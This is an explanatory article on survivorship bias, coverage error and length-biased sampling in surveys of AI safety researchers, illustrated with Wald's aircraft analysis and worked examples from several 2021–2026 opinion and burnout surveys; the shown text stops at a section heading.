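# Sampling design and survivorship bias in surveys of AI safety researchers

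## Who is missing when a survey reaches only people still in the field

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is technical. Researchers look for ways to make an AI model pursue what its developers intend (alignment), study what happens inside the model (interpretability), or test it for dangerous capabilities before release. Others work on policy, such as which tests a government should require. Funders, training programmes and academics survey people in the field to learn how dangerous they think AI is, how they entered the field and whether they plan to stay.

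Most of these surveys reach people who are working in the field at the time. Someone who spent a year on AI safety and then went back to ordinary software engineering usually gets no invitation, and neither does someone who applied to ten programmes and got into none. Leaving these people out hardly matters for some questions but can make the answers to others badly wrong.

AI safety has no licence, required degree or professional body that keeps a list of members, so a survey of the field can't start from a register, as a survey of doctors can. People in the field work at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at non-profits, at government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and in university departments, and some work alone on a grant. Contracts are often short, and many newcomers move from one temporary fellowship to the next, so a person can leave the field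 within months without anyone recording it. Even the number of people in the field is uncertain, since every estimate depends on which organisations and jobs it includes.

### Target population, sampling frame and the errors between them

A survey's target population is everyone its conclusion should describe. To reach these people, researchers need a sampling frame, which is the list or procedure they use to find and invite people. In AI safety, the frame might be the staff pages of thirty organisations or a link posted on a forum. Coverage error is error caused by the frame leaving out part of the target population. Nonresponse bias is error caused by differences between the invited people who answer and those who do not.

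Researchers who send 200 survey invitations and get 120 answers know that 80 people did not respond, and can write to them again. They have no such record of people outside the sampling frame, and even a 95% response rate gives no information about those people.

Sampling frames also go out of date. According to Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames*, the agency's guidelines for its own surveys, a frame can omit units that belong on it and keep "dead units" that do not. A staff page last updated in spring, for example, omits people hired since then and still lists people who have left.

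An incomplete sampling frame biases a survey only if the people missing from it differ systematically from the people in it. The section *Representation* in Matthew Salganik's social research textbook *Bit by Bit* makes this point and adds that a larger sample does not fix the problem. More respondents reduce random error but not necessarily bias, so a very large survey can give a precise but wrong estimate.

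Survivorship bias is error from studying only the people or organisations that remain, when those that are gone differ. Whether a survey of current AI safety researchers has this bias depends on its target population. If the survey aims to describe people who work on AI safety today, leaving out former researchers causes no error. But if someone uses the same answers to describe people who go into AI safety, the target population also includes everyone who left, and the sampling frame omits them.

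### What Abraham Wald wrote about damaged aircraft

People usually illustrate survivorship bias with a story about Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War. In the popular version, American officers notice that returning bombers have many bullet holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so they want to put more armour on the fuselage. Wald tells them to armour the engines, because the planes hit there did not return.

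In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman checked this story against the documents and found very little evidence for its best parts. Wald's dry, technical memoranda contain no advice about armour, and his group's general policy was to answer the military's questions and leave the decisions to the military. But a postscript to the article cites a later account by W. Allen Wallis, who had led the group. Wallis wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald had used the missing hits to infer which parts were vulnerable. So the core of the story stands, but the dramatic exchange with the officers has no source.

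The memoranda are more useful for thinking about surveys than the legend is. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, pointed out that damage to returning planes cannot by itself show both where planes get hit and which hits are fatal. Suppose a plane has two areas and every hit on the returning planes is in the first. Enemy fire may never strike the second area, or every plane hit there may crash. The returning planes look the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, Wald needed to know from some other source how hits were spread over all planes, including the lost ones. He suggested working this out from the dispersion of the guns, or firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they landed.

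A made-up example in the memoranda shows the method at work. Of 400 planes, 359 return. Among them 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four, which makes 202 hits in all. Wald assumes that only hits bring planes down and that earlier hits do not make a later one more dangerous. Call the chance of surviving a single hit q. Planes that took two hits then return with probability q², planes that took three with probability q³, and so on. Dividing each group of returning planes by its chance of returning gives the number that must have taken that many hits, and these numbers have to add up to the 160 planes that did not come home untouched:

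68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is about 0.85. The ten planes that return with four hits therefore stand for about nineteen that took four.

Wald assumes that each part of the plane is hit in proportion to its surface area. The engines make up 26.9% of the surface but account for only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. Since the overall chance of surviving a hit is 0.85, the chance of surviving a hit on the engines is 0.85 × 0.193 / 0.269, or 0.61, so 39% of engine hits bring the plane down. The fuselage has 34.6% of the surface and 38.6% of the hits on returning planes, and the same calculation shows that 5% of fuselage hits bring the plane down. Analysts used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars, although the Center for Naval Analyses didn't publish Wald's memoranda until 1980.

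The calculation depends on knowing how many planes set out and having a reasonable belief about what happened to all of them, including those that were lost. Surveys of AI safety researchers usually lack the equivalent of either. Surveying current researchers is like inspecting the 359 planes on the airfield without knowing that 400 set out.

### Leavers, non-entrants and people who do the work under another name

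A stayer is someone still working in AI safety, and a leaver is someone who did and stopped. A non-entrant considered joining, tried to join or could have joined, but did not. Old staff pages and lists of past fellows can help to find leavers. Non-entrants are harder to find. Whoever rejected an applicant has a record of them, but nobody keeps a list of people who briefly considered AI safety and took other work without applying.

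A survey can also miss people who do safety work under another name. A security engineer may test whether a language model will leak private data, and an academic may study how machine learning systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, without either of them using the words "AI safety". They belong to the target population of any survey that claims to describe people who do safety work, but a sampling frame built from AI safety organisations omits them. This omission is not survivorship bias, because they have not left the field. Statistics Canada describes the same problem in business surveys, where a firm classified under the wrong industry is missing from one category and counted wrongly in another. Someone who leaves a safety role can also join this group by moving to a product team and continuing to run much the same tests there.

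Leaving an employer is different from leaving the field, but news coverage tends to conflate the two. NDTV, in *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, lists researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024 to 2026. One is Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future, more powerful systems and resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products. He then joined Anthropic and continued the same kind of research. Anthropic's founders had also quit OpenAI to form the company in 2021, as the Associated Press recalled in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported the exit of a senior safety and policy executive after several former OpenAI staff had already moved to Anthropic. A study of OpenAI as an employer would count everyone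 who left the company as a departure, while a study of the field would count those who went on doing safety work at Anthropic as having stayed.

Mrinank Sharma seems clearly to have left the field. Sharma had led safeguards research at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026 to write and to study poetry, according to Financial Express, in *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). The article's main subject, Jacob Coxon, is harder to classify. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026, which was only a change of employer, then quit the AI industry altogether in September with a public warning about its dangers. Coxon's job was training new models on very large amounts of data. If the target population is people whose job is safety research, Coxon was never in it and so cannot have left. If it is people inside AI companies who take the danger seriously, Coxon was a member and has now left.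 Researchers have to choose a definition before they count anyone, and also have to decide smaller matters such as whether a four-month gap between grants counts as leaving.

### How large the error is

Suppose that a share p of all entrants is still in the field. Write S for the average answer of the stayers and L for the average answer that the leavers would give. The average over all entrants is

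pS + (1 − p)L

A survey of stayers alone gives S. Subtracting the true average from it leaves the error:

S − pS − (1 − p)L = (1 − p)(S − L)

So the error is the share of people who have left the field, multiplied by how differently they would have answered from those who stayed. If either is close to zero, the error is small.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of entrants stay in the field, and that 80% of stayers and 40% of leavers think their training prepared them well. The true figure for all entrants is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40%, or 64%, so a survey of stayers overstates it by 16 percentage points. If nobody has surveyed the leavers, their figure could be anything from 0 to 100%. The figure for all entrants could then be anywhere from 48% to 88%, and surveying more stayers would not narrow that range.

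People who left the field and people who stayed differ more on some questions than on others, so the error from missing those who left can vary in size, or even in sign, within a single questionnaire. It therefore makes little sense to call a whole survey biased or unbiased.

Official statisticians use the formula for people a census misses. Ferreira and Goyeneche (2026), in *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample*, apply it to Uruguay's 2023 census, which missed an estimated 10.3% of the population. In Montevideo, the capital, the census missed about 18% of people in the poorest areas and about 3% in the richest. Across the country, it missed young adults more often than older people. The counted population was therefore older and better off than the actual population.

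Two corrections tried there fell short for reasons that also apply to surveys of AI safety researchers. Government records restored the headcount but held no information on schooling or housing, so they could not correct the results on those subjects. The statistical office also tried filling in absent households with answers from similar households it had counted, but its estimates hardly changed because the borrowed answers came from people already in the data. Similarly, someone who learned exactly how many researchers had left AI safety, but assumed that they thought like their former colleagues, would have the right headcount and nearly the same survey results as before. Weighting counts some respondents more than others to make up for unequal chances of being reached or of answering. It can do better, but only if some respondents resemble the missing people in the ways that matter for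 the question.

### Why short careers nearly vanish from a survey

A survey taken on one date tends to include people in proportion to how long they stay in the field. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling, and its effect can be much larger than people expect.

If 100 people enter AI safety every year, and half stay for one year and half for nine, then after nine years the field will hold 500 people. Of these, 450 will be long-stayers, 50 from each of the nine intakes, and 50 will be short-stayers, all from the latest intake. Short-stayers will therefore be 10% of the people in the field, even though they are half of everyone who ever entered it.

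The error formula gives the same result. An entry cohort is everyone who entered in the same period, including those who later left. The last nine yearly cohorts contain 900 people, of whom 500 remain, so p is 5/9. Short-stayers make up 10% of those who remain and 100% of the 400 who left, so their share of all 900 is 5/9 × 10% + 4/9 × 100% = 50%. A survey of the 500 would understate that share by 40 points even if all of them answered.

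The average entrant in this example stays in the field for five years, but the people the survey reaches will stay for 8.2 years on average (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9). The survey cannot measure that figure because their careers are still running. Such data are called censored, meaning they show only that someone had not left when last observed. If the survey asks how long people have worked in the field so far, the average answer will be about 4.1 years, which is too short, because it reaches people halfway through their careers on average.

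Labour economists met this problem when measuring how long unemployment lasts. The standard American source, the Current Population Survey, questions people at one point in time, before many of their spells without work have ended. *How Long is a Spell of Unemployment?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, took completed spells from a panel (a group of people surveyed repeatedly) and reduced them to the kind of data that a one-date survey collects. Even the best estimates from the reduced data were seriously biased.

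Growth in AI safety reduces this effect, because the newest cohorts are the largest and their short-stayers have not yet left. If entry grows by 21% a year, then for every 50 short-stayers in the latest cohort there are 50 long-stayers from that cohort, 50/1.21 from the year before, 50/1.21² from the year before that, and so on through nine cohorts. The long-stayers add up to about 236, so the share of short-stayers rises from 10% to about 17.5%, still far below half. If entry doubled every year, the share would reach only about a third. It could approach half only if almost everybody in the field had arrived within the past year.

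In the first example, 10% of the staff on the day of the survey are short-stayers. That figure correctly describes current staff, but it would be a mistake to read it as the chance that a newcomer will leave within a year.

### Which questions a survey of stayers can answer

A survey of people still in the field is the right way to find out what current researchers think. If a government wants to know how many people now working on alignment expect a catastrophe, it doesn't need to survey anyone who left in 2023, because leavers are outside its target population. The survey can still miss people who work alone or under another name, and those who respond may differ from those who don't.

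A survey can usefully ask people still in the field why they have considered leaving, but those reasons have not yet been enough to make them go. Someone who stayed despite poor management may name it as the field's worst problem, even if most people who left did so because their grants ended.

It is even harder to learn whether training works by surveying only people who stayed in the field. Suppose two programmes each have 50 alumni in the field today, but one trained 60 people and the other trained 500. They look identical in a survey of current researchers, because it doesn't show how many people each programme trained, and the alumni of both may speak warmly of them. Even with those totals, the comparison would be incomplete, since one programme may have admitted people who would have found jobs in the field anyway.

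When a survey is repeated over time, departures from the field can also look like changes of opinion. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers agree that their employers act responsibly and 40 disagree. Over the next year, 20 of those who disagree leave the field, nobody joins, and nobody changes their mind. The next survey finds 60 of 80 in agreement, so agreement appears to have risen from 60% to 75%. Surveying the original 100 again, including those who left, would show that no opinions had changed.

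The public resignations make it plausible that something like this has happened at the AI companies, but they do not all point the same way. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Coxon resigned, key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Financial Express. Coxon and Hubinger might therefore give similar answers to a question about the size of the danger, and S − L could be small on that question. They differ more over the company's conduct. Coxon accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, whereas Hubinger said that it was trying its best, while conceding that it had no plan for aligning superintelligent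 systems. A survey of stayers would probably be less accurate on whether the companies can be trusted than on the risk of extinction.

Guesses about what leavers think rest on a few famous cases. The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but a researcher whose grant runs out has no employer to denounce and seldom writes a public letter. The leavers whose opinions are known may therefore be very unrepresentative of leavers as a whole.

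## Opinion surveys by staff list, open call and invitation, 2021 to 2026

There is no register of AI safety researchers, so anyone surveying them has to find them first. Some surveys recruited through employers, some through a link posted on a forum, and others from among the guests at an event or people who had written well-known papers. Each method leaves out different people. The surveys from 2021 and 2024 are too old to show what researchers think today, but their designers described the methods and many of the flaws in unusual detail.

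### Staff lists

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people (about 38%) answered. The median answer was 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, but individual answers ranged from about 1% to about 99%.

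Bensinger wrote to MIRI's research team directly. At OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a representative passed the survey on to colleagues. The total of 117 researchers reached is therefore partly an estimate. The Berkeley representative gave a number from memory. The Oxford representative deliberately chose a broad group, five to eight of whom may not have counted as researchers on the subject. At OpenAI the survey went to a Slack channel with 85 members, with a request that only people who fitted the description reply, and the total includes an estimate of how many did fit. The response rate would be 44% if the survey reached 100 suitable people and 31% if it reached 140. Without a full list of names, Bensinger also could not check who had not answered.

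A staff list normally omits people who have left, but for this survey Bensinger also wrote to a few who had recently quit OpenAI, most of them suggested by Beth Barnes, who still worked there. The likely reason is that Anthropic's founders had just left OpenAI. Omitting them would have been a coverage error, because they were no longer on OpenAI's staff list and Anthropic was not among the organisations surveyed.

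The questionnaire also covered people who had left safety research. Respondents could tick a box that read "I'm doing (or have done) a lot of technical AI safety research", or a similar one for governance and strategy. Someone at OpenAI who had moved from safety to a product team could take part and describe themselves accurately. Someone who had left for a bank could have ticked the same box, but wouldn't have been on the staff lists used to send out the survey. Because the box combines present and past work, the results can't show whether current and former safety researchers disagreed.

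### What Bensinger's checks could detect

Some people received the survey almost two weeks later than others, so Bensinger compared response rates by date, counting only respondents who named an employer. The rate was about 30% for people who received the survey on 3 or 4 May, 29% for 10 May and 28% for 15 to 17 May. Having less time to answer doesn't seem to have discouraged people from responding. However, the comparison must have left out some of the people invited, because only 27 of the 117 named an employer, and that is 23%, lower than all three rates.

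Bensinger also checked whether colleagues at MIRI were more likely to respond than others. They made up 17 of the 117 people invited (15%) and 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer (19%). These shares are close, but another 17 respondents named no employer. Up to 12 of them could have worked at MIRI, so MIRI's share of all 44 respondents could be anywhere from 11% to 39%. No respondent named DeepMind, so either no one there answered or those who did chose not to name their employer.

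Both checks compare response rates between groups, and neither can detect a link between answering and opinion. Suppose half the people in every organisation are very worried about AI, and 50% of them answer the survey but only 20% of the others do. Every organisation then has a response rate of 35% and passes both checks, but 71% of the respondents are very worried.

The size of this distortion follows from a simple rule about odds, meaning the number of people who hold an opinion divided by the number who don't. Call r the number of times as likely people with the opinion are to answer as people without it. Then

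odds among respondents = r × odds among everyone invited

In the example, the true odds are 1 to 1 and r is 50/20, or 2.5. The odds among respondents are therefore 2.5 to 1, a share of 71%.

The rule also gives the difference in response rates needed to overturn a result. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the two university centres would put the risk in the first question above 10%. Of the 19 respondents who said they did technical or strategy research at those places, 11 (58%) put it above 10%. Those are odds of about 1.4, compared with odds of 4 for 80%. For the prediction to hold among everyone invited there, researchers with low estimates must have been about 2.9 times as likely to respond as those with high ones. With only 19 respondents, chance could explain part of the gap, but the survey is still evidence against the prediction,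 even though most people did not respond.

People with high estimates may have been keener to take part. Bensinger noticed that they left many more written comments than people with low estimates. Respondents may also have adjusted their answers because they knew that the person asking considered the risk high. In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the post that reported the answers, one reader tentatively attributed the estimates being higher than in other surveys to three small effects: chance, respondents knowing who was asking, and a tendency for estimates given publicly and by name elsewhere to be lower.

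### The open call

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, recruited respondents through an open call. In early 2024 it posted *Survey for alignment researchers!* on the web forum LessWrong, with a link to an anonymous form. For each researcher who completed the form, the company promised $40 to a safety charity of the researcher's choice. When a reader asked whether someone who had only taken an introductory course counted as an alignment researcher, the company replied that it would encourage anyone associated with alignment to answer.

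*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 people who responded to an open call. A longer version, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, adds a parallel survey of about 250 people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The alignment survey has no response rate because nobody knows how many alignment researchers saw the call.

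The sample included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and several well-known non-profits. Most were under 30. About 18% led or helped lead an alignment organisation. About 75% had done the work for more than a year, but only about 40% had done it for two years or more.

One reader gave up on the survey because it was long and had many compulsory questions. They expected busy people to do the same, leaving a sample skewed towards people who were junior, less involved and often not fully employed in the field. They also expected the "leaders" in the sample to mostly run small or informal groups. The company replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, that respondents came from more than twenty organisations it could list, and that the $40 donation for 15 minutes amounted to $160 an hour.

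The reply shows that the sample was not mainly hobbyists, but it doesn't settle the objection, because a single respondent from OpenAI is enough to put OpenAI on the list. The share of leaders even gives the objection some support. Only a handful of people are in charge of an organisation of fifty, so a sample in which nearly one person in five leads something probably leans towards small groups. A donation to a safety charity mainly attracts people who still think well of such charities, so someone who had left the field disillusioned would have had little reason to spend fifteen minutes on the form.

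AE Studio also reported that stricter rules about whom to include did not significantly change the main results. This check would have shown whether students and hobbyists were skewing the averages, but it compares respondents only with other respondents. More than 60% of the sample supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. Suppose the field had 500 researchers, and that 60% of the 125 who answered supported a pause, compared with 30% of the 375 who never saw the call. True support would be 37.5%, but the survey could still show about 60% after dropping newcomers, unfunded respondents or everyone under 30.

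Researchers need outside data to learn about the people a survey missed, because filtering the responses can't reveal them. A commenter from MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, supplied some for AE Studio's survey. Men outnumbered women almost 9 to 1 in AE Studio's sample, compared with 2.6 to 1 among applicants to MATS for summer 2024 and 4 to 1 among the people it had trained the previous winter. AE Studio then found a ratio of about 5 to 1 among its respondents with less than six months' experience. Newcomers may have included a higher proportion of women than earlier entrants did, or the call may have missed many of the women who were joining. The comparison can't decide between these explanations, because applicants are not the same as entrants.

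### A "census" that people join to find work

The EA Forum's *Surveys* page lists a 2024 call titled "Fill out this census of everyone interested in reducing catastrophic AI risks". It came from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. It was a voluntary register for matching people with jobs, rather than a true census, which tries to count everyone. It required only a name, an email address and a CV or LinkedIn profile. 80,000 Hours offered to share the entries with more than 100 possible employers and co-founders. By 2026 it had moved the register to an account system on its website.

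People looking for their first job in the field, or whose grant is about to end, have much more to gain from signing up than a researcher with a secure post at an AI company, who also may not want their employer to find out. So although the call invited people already working in AI safety, the register probably contains too many job-seekers and too few settled staff.

Entries that people have stopped updating are harder to interpret. People may have no further use for the register because they found a good job in AI safety or because they gave up and moved to another field, so a count of lapsed entries would mix the two groups. Unlike anonymous surveys, the register records the names of people who wanted to enter the field and perhaps never did. A researcher could find out what became of them, but would need fresh permission because they agreed to share their details for hiring.

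### Invitation to a summit, a conference or an author list

The Summit on Existential Security brings together people who work on existential risks, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25%, the average was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Attendees also estimated the year by which there was an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033.

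These figures come from the 59 people who allowed the organisers to publish their answers. The organisers did not report how many others attended, or how many answered but withheld permission. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the event, describes in *Summit on Existential Security 2023* how an earlier edition chose its guests. Eight advisers picked people for their work and for how useful they might be to other guests, and about 25 others recommended people from their own networks, for about 160 places in total. If the 2026 edition chose guests in a similar way, the survey mostly reached people whom someone in the organisers' circle already knew and valued.

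To be counted, a respondent had to join the field, receive an invitation, attend, answer and agree to publication. The rule about odds extends to these five filters because their effects multiply. Suppose worried people are only 1.2 times as likely as others to pass each one. The combined r is then 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and an evenly divided population would look 71% worried.

A critic on the forum where the results appeared argued that the organisers had invited people who largely shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of that group, polled them, and presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Some of the memos had urged more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for that work. One of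 the organisers replied that guests' votes had decided which memos became prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The organisers could test the second claim by comparing early answers with late ones, but this would not address the more serious complaint, which is about the choice of guests.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, started from publications. They divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 topics and, for each topic, invited each key paper's first author, along with some co-authors and other specialists. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 people, including 45 chosen to fill gaps in the topics covered, and sent reminders. Fifty-three people answered, about one in ten. The advantage of an author list over a staff list is that it still includes people who published and later left the field. But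 it omits everyone who left before publishing anything, and in a field with many short fellowships that could be a large group.

O'Brien and colleagues asked whether solving each topic's problems would greatly reduce severe harm and whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. They asked people to rate only topics they knew, so the top topic's rank is based on three ratings of importance and four of tractability. All but one of the 53 respondents named at least one topic as both important and tractable, which O'Brien and colleagues read as a strong signal to funders. The signal is weaker than it looks because researchers who decide that a topic is hopeless tend to stop working on it, and may be less willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. Those who remain will usually think that progress is possible.

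*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, August 2026) reports a survey of 93 people about the place of research with human participants in AI safety and ethics. The team recruited mainly from the attendee database of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but also posted on social media and searched for people who had written influential papers. From the database they chose only people with some research standing, such as a published paper or a senior position. About 71% of the respondents worked or studied at universities, and only seven worked in industry, where much of the best-known safety research takes place.

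In this sample, 85% had at least two years' research experience, compared with about 40% in AE Studio's. The questions differed, since Bo and colleagues asked about AI research in general and AE Studio asked about alignment. Even so, sampling from a database of established researchers will produce a very different estimate of the field's experience than posting a link on a forum. Requiring respondents to have a paper or a senior post also makes length-biased sampling worse, because people with short careers seldom get either.

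Bo and colleagues acknowledged that researchers who dislike human studies may not have taken the survey. They found that technical researchers valued such studies less than social scientists did, and argued that the true difference must be larger than the one they measured. That follows if most of the missing sceptics are technical researchers, but the true difference could be smaller if many are social scientists.

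### Whether sceptics stay away and the alarmed remain

People often say that surveys of AI safety researchers exaggerate the danger, because people who think it is small never join the field or soon leave. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes a parallel argument about forecasts of human-level AI. People who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and more likely still to work on AGI, so experts' forecasts would be too early even if expertise itself had no effect on forecasts. In a collection of older forecasts, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median researcher elsewhere in AI.

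AI Impacts acknowledges that AGI researchers may have known more. It still treats the gap between the groups as a rough upper limit on the bias, reasoning that selection could explain at most the whole gap. That limit is too low if expertise has the opposite effect from selection. For example, if learning about AGI made people expect it to arrive five years later, a 20-year gap would imply a selection effect of 25 years.

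The same difficulty arises with opinions about AI's dangers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that the least concerned were the least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Studying these ideas may make people more worried, in which case safety researchers are worried because they know more, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. A survey on a single date can't distinguish between these explanations.

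Very few people take up a career to prevent a disaster they don't believe in, so some selection at entry is almost certain. This selection matters when someone quotes the summit's 25% as what "experts" believe, because surveys of AI authors in general draw on a much larger group, whose members didn't have to care about safety to be included.

There is much less evidence that sceptics leave first. None of these surveys followed people who left, and there are good reasons to expect the opposite pattern. The most alarmed researchers may quit because they think their employer is making things worse, as some public resignations suggest, or because the work has worn them down. Some move into campaigning, where a survey of researchers will miss them. If the summit's average of 34% is the view of stayers (S) and 60% of entrants have stayed (p), the error formula, (1 − p)(S − L), gives an error of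 roughly 10 points in either direction for plausible values of L, the leavers' average. The average for all entrants would be about 24% if leavers would say 10%, so the survey would overstate it, and about 44% if leavers would say 60%, so the survey would understate it.

People with very low or very high estimates of the risk may also be missing. Someone who puts the risk at 1% has little reason to work on it, and someone who puts it at 90% may see no point in research. Suppose 300 people are split equally between estimates of 1%, 30% and 90%, and 10, 50 and 20 of them respectively join the field. The average estimate among those who join is 41%, almost the same as the 40% among all 300, but 63% of them hold the middle view, compared with 33% of the original group. A survey of this field would get the original group's average about right but understate how much its members disagree. The near-unanimous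 belief in tractable topics among O'Brien's respondents fits this pattern, although it is far from proof.

### How an average can move when opinions do not

One of the summit's results depended heavily on who attended. The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The average was −0.14. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more, and people who expected it later leaned towards fewer. For example, the published average would result if the first group made up 43% of respondents and averaged +0.2, and the second averaged −0.4 (these figures are invented). If the first group then made up 75% of the guests at the next summit, the average would rise to +0.05 without anyone changing their mind. Journalists could then report that the field's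 leaders now favoured more spending.

Comparisons between different surveys are even less reliable. The median answer to Bensinger's second question was 30% in 2021 and the summit's median was 25% in 2026, but this is weak evidence that concern fell, because the surveys asked different questions and reached different people. Bensinger asked about any drastic loss caused by AI systems not doing what was intended, with no deadline, while the summit asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100. Even an exact repeat of Bensinger's procedure would reach different people now, because the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024.

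To separate changes of opinion from changes of membership, a researcher has to know which people answered both times. Write M₁ and M₂ for the averages of everyone in the first and second surveys, and C₁ and C₂ for the averages of the people who took part in both. Then

M₂ − M₁ = (C₂ − C₁) + [(M₂ − C₂) − (M₁ − C₁)]

The first term is the change among people who answered twice. The part in square brackets is the effect of people coming and going.

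Suppose 60 people answer the first survey. The 40 who will answer again put the risk at 30% on average, and the 20 who will drop out put it at 45%, so the overall average, M₁, is 35%. A year later the same 40 put it at 33% on average, and 20 newcomers put it at 15%, so M₂ is 27%. The overall average has fallen by 8 points, even though people who answered twice raised their estimates by 3 points on average, because the change in who answered lowered it by 11.

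The calculation requires matching each person's two answers. Bensinger had names for at least some of the 2021 respondents and removed them before publishing the data, so those people could be asked again, including any who have since left the field. AE Studio and O'Brien's team collected answers anonymously, so a repeat of either survey could compare only averages.

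## A 2026 survey of burnout and thoughts of leaving

A survey of current staff measures burnout less accurately than opinions about risk, because burnout itself makes people leave. A researcher may stay for years while putting the chance of catastrophe at 20%, but if they stop sleeping they may leave within months, and the survey would then miss them.

In a podcast interview recorded in June 2026, *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Spencer Greenberg, who writes about psychology and self-improvement, described a survey of about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. The most common problem was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome, a secret fear of not being good enough for the job (60%), burnout (59%) and guilt (56%). Just over half (52%) said such problems at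 least moderately hurt their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

### Who took part

Clearer Thinking, Greenberg's organisation, posted what appears to be the invitation on the EA Forum. Anyone working on "high-impact problems" could take part, such as AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health and nuclear safety. The anonymous questionnaire took 5 to 15 minutes and asked whether people had psychological difficulties in their work, how serious these were, what form they took and what had helped.

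The invitation also welcomed people who used to do such work, which few surveys of the field do. But people who have given up on these causes have probably stopped reading the forum too, and Greenberg didn't report how many respondents were former workers. He did say that the respondents were mostly aged 25 to 45, with less than ten years in their field.

He gave no breakdown by cause either. If half of the 80 respondents worked on AI safety, the share of them who had considered cutting back or leaving could be anything from 0 to 90% and still fit an overall figure of 45%. One forum post presented the results as evidence about AI safety, on the unchecked assumption that AI safety researchers were about as strained as the other respondents, or more so.

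Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that the number of respondents also varied by question, from 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people gave up partway. Suppose 110 people started the survey and only 60 reached the question about leaving, of whom 27 (45%) said they had considered it. The share of all 110 who had considered leaving could then be anywhere from 25%, if none of the 50 who dropped out had, to 70%, if all of them had.

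Respondents picked their problems from a list, and the median respondent picked six. Such lists produce higher figures than open questions. For instance, 22% of respondents ticked fear of death, but only about 9% mentioned it when describing their difficulties in their own words. The question about how hard the work had been on people's mental health had no option for work that had improved it, and a couple of respondents complained about this.

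### The healthy worker effect

Occupational health researchers have long known about the healthy worker effect. Employers tend to hire fit people, and those who become ill, whether or not the job made them ill, tend to leave. The people still employed are therefore healthier, as a group, than the general public and than everyone who ever held the job. The part of the effect caused by people leaving is a form of survivorship bias.

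Fox and Collier measured both parts in 1976, among men who had worked with vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make PVC plastic, in British factories. They compared the number of deaths with the number expected among men of the same ages in the general population. Within five years of starting work, the men's deaths were as low as 37% of the expected number. By fifteen years after they started, this advantage had practically disappeared. Among the men still alive at fifteen years, mortality relative to expectation was about 50% higher in those who had left the industry than in those still in it.

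A difference of that size can make a dangerous job look safe in a study of current workers. In a hypothetical case where stayers died at 80% of the expected rate, leavers died at 120%, and the two groups were equally large, the men as a whole would die at the expected rate. A study of only the current workforce would find a death rate 20% lower than the public's.

A similar effect may explain why many of Greenberg's respondents had thought about leaving, but very few seemed to have clinical depression or an anxiety disorder. This surprised Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him. Greenberg's explanation was that most people's difficulties were real but not severe enough to be a disorder. He may be right, but people whose strain did turn into illness may already have left, or may be on sick leave and not answering surveys. The respondents' advice to newcomers fits this second explanation, since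 many warned that people who sacrifice too much burn out and have to leave or change their work.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

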